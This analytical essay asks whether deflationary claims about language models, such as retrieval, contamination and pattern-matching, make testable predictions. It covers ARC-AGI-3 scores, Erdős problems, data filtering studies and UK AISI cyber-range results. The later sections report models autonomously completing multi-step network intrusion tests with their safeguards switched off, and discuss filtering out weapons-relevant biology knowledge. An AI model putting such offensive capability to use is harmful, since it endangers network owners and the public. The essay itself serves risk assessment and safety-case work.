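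The scores rose rapidly, but they depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. In July, OpenAI tested similar features on the public games.

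| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | Unpublished | 0.50% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Unpublished | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unpublished | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The 99.9% is still a real result, since the adapter doesn't reveal the rules of any game. It measures how well the model plays when it can keep its earlier reasoning.

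Chollet kept to what he had said in the spring. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier.

ARC Prize also reported that one of its own predictions had failed. It had expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games they could solve. For comparison, it had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded their median number of actions on each level. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, but this doesn't change its position, because it had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

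The same report contains an awkward result for Chollet's revised account. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness, more than at the "low" setting (17.5%) and far more than any model had scored in March. If adapting to novelty requires a search through chains of reasoning, a model that doesn't reason before it moves should do badly. The test is imperfect because Astra could still see the result of each move and write notes, which may have substituted for reasoning. But anyone who holds the revised account should say what score without reasoning would count against it.

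Chollet's record therefore doesn't support the charge of stretching. He made predictions, admitted when they failed and changed his forecasts, but his account now covers much less. In June 2024 he claimed that language models can't adapt to novelty, and by 2026 he claimed this only of models that answer without any search. Kambhampati's group narrowed its account in the same way when it put o1 in a new class.

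One part of Chollet's position remains hard to refute. In the o3 post, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If a new benchmark turns up no such tasks, a skeptic can always say that the next one will. A version with a deadline would be testable, such as the prediction that a given team will create such a task within a year.

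### Other skeptics on the same results

*Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* describes a talk in which Chollet attributed the models' apparent progress in some weak areas to superficial fixes by human annotators. This explanation predicts that the gains will disappear on tasks the annotators haven't seen. It may explain why a chatbot starts answering a famous trick question correctly, but it poorly explains rising scores on games that ARC Prize has kept unpublished.

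In July 2026, before Astra's release, a reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge took a harder line. Citing Popper, the reader wrote that even a score of 100% on ARC-AGI would be "irrelevant" because the test exists to refute claims of human-level intelligence. No single test proves general intelligence, but Popper's standard applies to skeptics too. Their claim that models can't adapt to unfamiliar tasks can also be refuted, and a perfect score on such tasks should refute it.

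GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes in a shorthand it invented, using them to record the state of a game and plan moves in order. Marcus holds that reasoning requires explicit symbols and had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. On the day ARC Prize published Astra's scores, he called Astra's use of these notes "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026).

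He may be right that symbols helped. But if Astra had failed, he could have blamed its lack of symbols, so it is unclear what result would have counted against his account. He needs to specify whether a network must have symbolic machinery built in or whether learning to write symbols down is enough.

Marcus's other remarks in the same post, which he labels very tentative, are easier to test. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers can be verified. He also points to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage bet on at the end of 2024. To his knowledge, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Because they agreed on the list nearly two years earlier, Marcus can't adjust it to fit new models.

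### Open mathematical problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former chief product officer, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. According to The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here's why this matters beyond mathematics*, Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found existing literature. Weil later deleted his post.

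Anyone who had predicted retrieval would have been right. Researchers can check later claims the same way, by searching the literature for an earlier solution and comparing any they find with the model's.

In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 281, in number theory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model, but Tao found its proof "rather different" from them. This counts against the claim that the model copied a stored proof, but it doesn't settle whether the model adapted one, because neither side had said beforehand how different a proof would have to be to rule that out.

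A much clearer result followed in May. Suppose you draw dots on paper and count the pairs that are exactly an inch apart. Nine dots in a three-by-three grid, with an inch between neighbors, give 12 such pairs. In 1946 Erdős suggested that, for large numbers of dots, the arrangement with the most such pairs roughly resembles a square grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by using ideas from different fields of mathematics to find a new family of arrangements with more pairs.

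Nine mathematicians verified the result, including Bloom, who had expected someone to prove Erdős right. If the model could only reproduce published solutions, it should have found nothing, or perhaps offered a faulty proof that Erdős was right. Bloom concluded that the model could understand academic papers well enough "to apply them in new ways". His judgment carries some weight because he had also exposed the October claim.

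Other companies soon reported successes. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic employees gave the same problem to isolated copies of their model, which often took a different route from OpenAI's. This is weaker evidence of originality because OpenAI had already announced its result, and knowing that the conjecture is false is a valuable hint. It therefore matters what the prompts contained. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when systems of polynomials can be reversed, and said that he had found it with Claude Fable 5.

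Blizovsky (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Erdős's Mathematical Problems*, on the Israeli science site Hayadan, that by mid-October AI companies had reported solving dozens of open problems since January. Mathematicians had checked some of the proofs, and so had Lean, a program that verifies each step. The most prominent results had not yet been through journal peer review.

Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. The solutions GPT-5 found in October 2025 could all have passed that check. Searching the literature is therefore as important as verifying the proof when testing a retrieval account.

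### Counting the failures

Announced successes also make models seem to succeed more often than they do. Tao warned in January that successes go viral while failures rarely get published. In a database of attempts on Erdős problems compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, models succeeded 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on easier problems.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". They add that developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost, and that outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the model.

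The two built a fixed test to fill most of these gaps. Bloom chose 68 of 652 problems that were still open, based on their difficulty and mathematical interest. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem, worked without human help and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

The gap between Astra and the others could easily be luck. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would have about a one in eight chance of solving none of the 68 (0.97⁶⁸ ≈ 0.13).

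A deflationist can't treat the 66 failures as evidence of retrieval, because as far as anyone knew, no human had solved these problems either. We would expect a low score whether a model reasons or retrieves. The two successes are more informative if nobody had already published solutions to those problems. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test doesn't solve the problem of contamination.

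It is also unclear how far the successes extend to other mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from Erdős problems, and that mathematicians are examining what makes these problems unusual. A deflationist could predict that if models succeed by combining published techniques, they will keep failing on problems that require a new theory. Someone would have to pick those problems in advance, preferably a mathematician with no stake in the outcome.

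Marcus's view that Astra does best where answers can be verified doesn't help much here. Lean can verify proofs, so he should expect successes in mathematics, and more of them wouldn't count against his view.

### When blaming contamination is fair

The fairest way to attribute a result to contamination is to show the source the model copied. Bloom could do this in October 2025 because the solutions were in the literature. Developers can do it by examining their own training data and models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and reported that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A score on this test could therefore be too high because of memorization or too low because of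 the faulty checks.

Even if nobody can produce a copy, an accusation of memorization can still be useful if it predicts something. For example, a model that relies on memorized problems should do worse on equally hard ones written after its training ended. Similarly, OpenAI mentions a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. The model could not have memorized that game, but it could have learned from the first Slay the Spire. A skeptic who thinks the first game explains the success should predict that the model will fail at a new game without a predecessor.

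The claim that contamination explains a surprising result is unfalsifiable when a critic says only that something similar must have been in the training data and the developer keeps that data secret. Chollet's exception for models trained on similar puzzles has this problem. ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games for ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders can't see whether a developer generated thousands of imitations for training. Chollet could make the exception easier to check by saying how similar the training games would have to be, and how much a model would have to train on them, for its success to count as memorization. Developers are also partly responsible, because they can't expect others to accept that a task was new to a model while they hide its training data.

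Another problem is that the word "contamination" covers a wide range of cases. In a 2026 lecture, Tao spoke of degrees of contamination, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. If that also counts as contamination, the term applies to most of the mathematics that people publish.

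In an interview, Patel read Chollet a problem from GSM8K, a set of school math questions. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and the model must say how many are some other age. (The answer is 11.) Chollet called GSM8K "a memorization benchmark" because a model only needs to put new numbers into stored templates. That may be true, and he could test it by listing the templates and predicting that models will fail on school problems that fit none of them. Without such a list, "template", like "pattern", can be applied to any problem a model happens to solve.

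### Claims about scaling

People who are impressed by language models also make claims that are hard to refute. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak and a strong version of the idea that models become more intelligent as developers use more computing power to train them.

The weak version says that a model's prediction error on new data falls according to a power law,

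error = a × computingᵏ,

where a and k are constants and k is negative, usually between −0.07 and −0.35. If k is −0.1, ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. This is easy to falsify, because the error might stop falling. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting on its own, since people care about what models can do.

On the strong version, new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. If a large model lacks some ability, a supporter can always say that a larger one will have it. They want supporters to name the abilities in advance, which is what critics ask of deflationists too.

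Even the suddenness may depend on how researchers measure an ability. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers jumps from 3% to 33% to 77%. Researchers who counted correct answers would see an ability emerge, even though the share of correct digits had improved steadily. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore recommend that researchers choose several measures and publish their predictions beforehand.

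Believers in scaling could also claim o3 as a success. Chollet wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything", because a larger GPT-4 would not have matched it. But Patel had told him in June 2024 that many believers in scaling also expected models to need extra computation while answering, and thought this would be fairly easy to add. Both sides had expected some addition of this kind to help, so o3's success favors neither.

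### Excuses for failures

Supporters of the models can also explain away failures by distinguishing competence from performance. *Deflating Deflationism* traces these terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is an internal ability, such as knowing the rules of grammar, and performance is how well someone shows it on a particular occasion. A tired or distracted speaker can make grammatical mistakes while still knowing the rules.

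People also make systematic mistakes, but these don't show that they can't read or remember. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" and don't notice that the story is about Noah. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. After studying words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", people confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list.

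Without a further test, though, "the model has the ability but didn't show it" can excuse any failure. A good excuse specifies the obstacle and includes a prediction that performance will recover once the obstacle is removed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an excuse of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8%. OpenAI blamed the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history.

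OpenAI then removed both obstacles. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra on unpublished games, which makes the excuse look stronger. Still, the harness doesn't fully explain Sol's low score, because even without the obstacles Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

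The same kind of test can show that an excuse is wrong. Strange names alone can't explain GPT-4's failures on the renamed planning problems, because it recovered little of its accuracy when Kambhampati's group told it what the names meant.

### The cost of fitting every result

An account that never fails a test can still lose support to one that makes riskier predictions. In an invented example, a model faces four new tasks. An elastic account gives success and failure equal probabilities of 0.5 on each task, while a rival account gives success a probability of 0.8. The model succeeds on all four. If the tasks are independent, the probability of this result is about 0.06 under the elastic account and 0.41 under the rival, so the result favors the rival by a factor of about 6.6.

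If the tasks are independent, the elastic account gave this outcome a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the rival gave it 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The evidence favors the rival by

(0.8/0.5)⁴ ≈ 6.6 to 1.

Someone who began by thinking the elastic account three times as likely as the rival should now think the rival about twice as likely as the elastic account, even though the elastic account was compatible with every result.

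The rival account was risky, because a single failure would have favored the elastic account by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 to 1. A bold deflationist who gave success a probability of only 0.1 would have done far worse than either, losing to the rival by 8⁴, or about 4,000 to 1. This may explain why people retreat to elastic accounts after a few surprises.

But deflationists who retreat in this way also get less credit when they are right. If the model had failed all four tasks, a deflationist who had given each failure a probability of 0.8 would have beaten the elastic account by the same 6.6 to 1. After eight failures in a row, the margin would be about 43 to 1.

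## Using a deflationary prediction in a risk assessment

An account that fits every result loses support slowly, as the likelihood calculation showed, but it is useless from the start to a risk assessor deciding whether a model is safe to release. The assessor needs to know before the test which harmful tasks the model will fail, how reliably, and under what conditions.

Reliability matters more in a risk assessment than in the dispute about retrieval. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). o1-preview lost about half its accuracy on renamed planning problems, which was interesting evidence about how it worked, but a similar loss on a harmful task would not be reassuring.

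### Inability arguments

Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system goes out of use.

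The simplest such argument for an AI model is that it can't do the harm, even without any safeguards. This is an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set one out for cyberattacks:

1. Describe a way the model could cause harm, such as helping someone who isn't a security expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
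2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real one. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
3. Test people of different skill levels, to learn what score would mean that the model had raised a non-expert to the level of an apprentice.
4. Test the model, and show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

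They recommend starting with the least sophisticated ways of causing harm. They reason that if the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

Deflationists should object to that last step. If a model's success depends on a task's familiarity and not its complexity, as Chollet claimed, a model could fail at a simple but unfamiliar attack and succeed at a sophisticated one that many websites describe. A safety case that relied on his account would have to order the tests by familiarity instead of difficulty.

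Testers can try only a limited number of tasks, but a retrieval account might still explain why the model would also fail the ones they didn't try. Assessors would have to specify where retrieval ends, show that the harmful task lies beyond that limit for this model's training data, and show that models reliably fail there. The k-coverage of a training set is this kind of limit, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot.

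*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists ways an inability argument for cyberattacks can go wrong. A deflationist could easily make two of these mistakes. One is circularity, where the evidence for an inability comes from a test whose designers already assumed it. For example, testers who are sure that models only retrieve might dismiss every correct answer as contamination and report that the model can't do the task. The other is equivocation, or using a key term in more than one sense. Someone might show that a model can't reproduce text it has never seen, call this "retrieval", and conclude that it can't carry out an attack it has never seen.

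Inability arguments have also become harder to make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on them at first, but would need other arguments once models crossed dangerous thresholds. By 2025, developers were already hesitating to make them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Both companies lacked good enough evidence that their models couldn't do the harm, though neither claimed that they definitely could. The claim that a model only matches patterns would not have provided any such evidence.

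### Removing the relevant text

The retrieval view makes one clear prediction that an assessor can use. If a model retrieves a capability from its training text, removing the relevant text before training should remove the capability.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge of biology that could be misused. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main stage of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless. This removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

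O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless background knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and they check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

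In that second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back, which suggests that it was absent from the models and not merely suppressed.

The prediction succeeded here, but its success is weak evidence that the model retrieves rather than reasons. Some of the questions ask what researchers observed in particular experiments, and a model can't work out those answers by reasoning, just as it couldn't work out the entries in the random tables of the coverage experiments. The distinction doesn't matter to the assessor, because the model lacks the knowledge either way.

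An inability argument based on filtering has to specify that the model has no access to the text that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions with the help of another model, and put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same warning about models that can search online. O'Brien and colleagues add that where a search would find the information, the model may offer little extra help, since a person could run the same search. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires understanding many technical papers.

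Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested something closer to a skill. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep the rest of biology. They could remove single tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one in the style of the American licensing exam, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The models' free-form answers to ordinary health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

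Filtering also worked better on larger models. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they chose medicine because their models were too weak to be used to study truly dangerous abilities.

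A filter can also miss some documents, and even a few can matter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) mentions a filter that caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, although fewer than half of the documents it removed were on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which happened to quote some French, and that the model still picked up basic French.

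If a capability survives filtering, a defender of the retrieval view can argue that some relevant text slipped through. To make the prediction falsifiable, someone has to estimate beforehand how much relevant text the filter misses and how much would be enough for a model to learn the capability. Outsiders can rarely check these estimates for commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

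### Facts that no document states

Even a perfect filter might fail if a model can work out a missing fact from hints elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extra training on documents that each contained one small clue, then asking about the fact the clues jointly implied. The clues were not in the prompt, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

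In one task, the documents gave distances between known cities and an unknown one with a name such as "City 50337". No document said that City 50337 was Paris, and the researchers left out cities within 2,000 kilometers so that no single distance would reveal the answer. After about 5,000 clues for each of five unknown cities, GPT-3.5 identified the city correctly 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food.

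| What each training document contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A distance or direction between an unknown city and a known one | Which city it was | Right 56% of the time |
| The result of a coin toss | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but the answers shifted in the right direction in 22 of 24 models |
| A number and the output of an unknown function | The function's formula | Usually right for simple formulas such as x + 14, poor for more complex ones |
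| Three numbers and their outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | 80% probability on the right value, against 50% for guessing |

GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave it. They left out the formulas to save money. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related later work in which models could describe behavior they had learned from examples, although their training data contained no description of it.

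These results refute the claim that a model can state only facts that some training document states. They are weaker evidence that filtering fails. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including its location and food, and only had to connect a new label to it. A filter of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used would have removed everything about Paris. The clues also came from thousands of documents on one narrow subject, whereas hints about a censored fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and thought that models of the time were unlikely to show it in cases that matter for safety.

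Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but Treutlein and colleagues found that the stronger model was better at combining hints. Neither team trained a leading model from scratch on filtered text, so we can't tell from their results which effect would matter more in a much larger model.

A developer could still write a usable prediction on this basis. The developer would name the subject, estimate the share of relevant documents that the filter removed, and predict that the model will score no better than chance on a fixed set of questions when it has no search tool and no documents in its prompt. Some of the questions should be about facts that the remaining text implies but doesn't state. If the model answered those correctly, the prediction would have failed, even if the model did no better than chance on the others.

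### A chain of known steps

Many harmful tasks require a long series of actions rather than a rare fact. Deflationists often say that a model "only recombines known steps" in these tasks, which sounds like a limit on what the model can do.

This claim could have been used to forecast results on "The Last Ones", a test built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test simulates a company's computer network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine groups that call for different skills. Models have often struggled with this kind of task. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes another cyber test, notes that they commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence.

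In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

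The recombination claim fits all of these results. A deflationist can say that a model that stops halfway knew the steps but couldn't join so many of them, and that a model that finishes joined steps it knew. To make a forecast, the deflationist has to say how many steps the model can join. In March 2026, for example, a deflationist could have forecast that no model would finish The Last Ones that year. That forecast would have been proved wrong after about a month, but an assessor could have used it until then and would have known when to stop using it.

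However, a small improvement in reliability can raise a limit on length considerably. If mistakes add up as in the planning example, with the same probability p of success at every step, the chance of finishing is p³². Three finishes in ten imply that p is about 96.3%, and six in ten imply about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the number of finishes, although with only ten attempts each, some of the difference may be luck. Under the same assumption, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a p of about 95.3%, which gives it even odds of completing a chain of 14 steps. Raising p to 98.4% would extend that to 43 steps.

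The formula is only a rough guide. It implies that Opus 4.6 should have finished about one attempt in five, but it finished none of ten, so some steps were probably much harder than others. The length of task a model can complete also depends on how much text it may write. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models and found that they got further the more text they were allowed to write, with no sign of leveling off. A forecast should therefore state this limit as well as the task length. It should also have an expiry date, because these lengths are growing quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models beat that trend too.

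AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy. The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted, but Zero Energy has stronger defenses and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this time AISI itself predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

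A deflationist who said that models can only follow attack routes they have read about would have expected both Astra models to fail, because AISI had never used the network before and nobody could have published a solution. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's judgment that the models carried out "original and experimental security research", which AISI hadn't seen from earlier models.

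A mistake in the network's setup made this test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models a better starting position. AISI can check how much this mattered by correcting the mistake and running the test again. A deflationist who thinks the models succeeded only because of the mistake should predict that they will fail the corrected test. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

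For an assessor, though, it may not matter whether the models invented anything. A novice who can suddenly do what only experts could do before is dangerous even if every step is in a textbook. The American research organization RAND concluded that AI agents have put offensive cyber within reach of novices, in a report titled *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). AISI concluded from The Last Ones alone that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it had access to them, and many real networks are small and weakly defended.

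The recombination claim could help with a different part of a safety case. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks, which developers can test for, from new kinds of attack, which they can only watch for after release. If models couldn't invent new kinds of attack, developers could concentrate on the conventional ones. A deflationist making this argument would have to define a new kind of attack in advance and explain why the research that AISI observed doesn't count.

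### Harms that don't depend on a limit

Deflationists have also predicted harms that don't depend on models being bad at any particular task, so even a model that passes every test of reasoning could cause them. In 2021, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that models would absorb biased and abusive language from their training text, and that readers would find meaning in fluent output whether or not any was there.

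One deflationary prediction is that models will state falsehoods fluently. Kempt and Lavie want to retire the parrot metaphor, but in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* they accept that it still explains why even very advanced models do this. On this account, a model produces text that looks like a suitable answer and has no direct way to compare it with the world. The account doesn't predict how often this will happen, so an assessor would still have to measure the error rate for each use.

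Misplaced trust can make the harm from such errors shrink more slowly than the number of errors. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and its users catch half of the mistakes, so 100 get through. A better model makes only 50 mistakes in the same number of answers, but its users trust it more and catch just 5 of them, so 45 get through. Mistakes have fallen by three-quarters, but uncaught mistakes have fallen by just over half. A deflationist could turn this idea into a forecast by predicting how much less carefully people will check a more accurate model.

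Data filtering directly tests the warning about abusive language. If models absorb such language from their training text, those trained on less of it should produce less of it. Rathi and Radford report that earlier studies found that they do, so the warning was right about the cause. The same studies also found that models that had seen little abusive text were harder to train to respond properly when users brought it up. This evidence concerns open abuse and is less informative about subtler biases, such as a model giving slightly worse career advice to women.

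Filtering has worked less well against abusive language than against knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but it also predicts that filtering will remove other kinds of specialized knowledge and only weaken other bad tendencies. If that is right, an assessor could use an inability argument for some kinds of harm but not others.

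Kempt and Lavie also think the parrot image itself may be a risk, because picturing a language model as a parrot "might dampen the demand for regulation". People may plausibly worry less about a machine that they believe can only repeat things, and an official who believed this in 2025 would have had little reason to prepare for Zero Energy. But Kempt and Lavie present no evidence of such an effect, and the image could also increase demand for regulation. Bender combines it with her call for severe testing, and someone who thinks a chatbot is a parrot may be keener to keep it out of hospitals and courts. Researchers could test the image's effect by describing the same model to two groups, as a parrot to one and in neutral terms to the other, and asking both which rules they would support.
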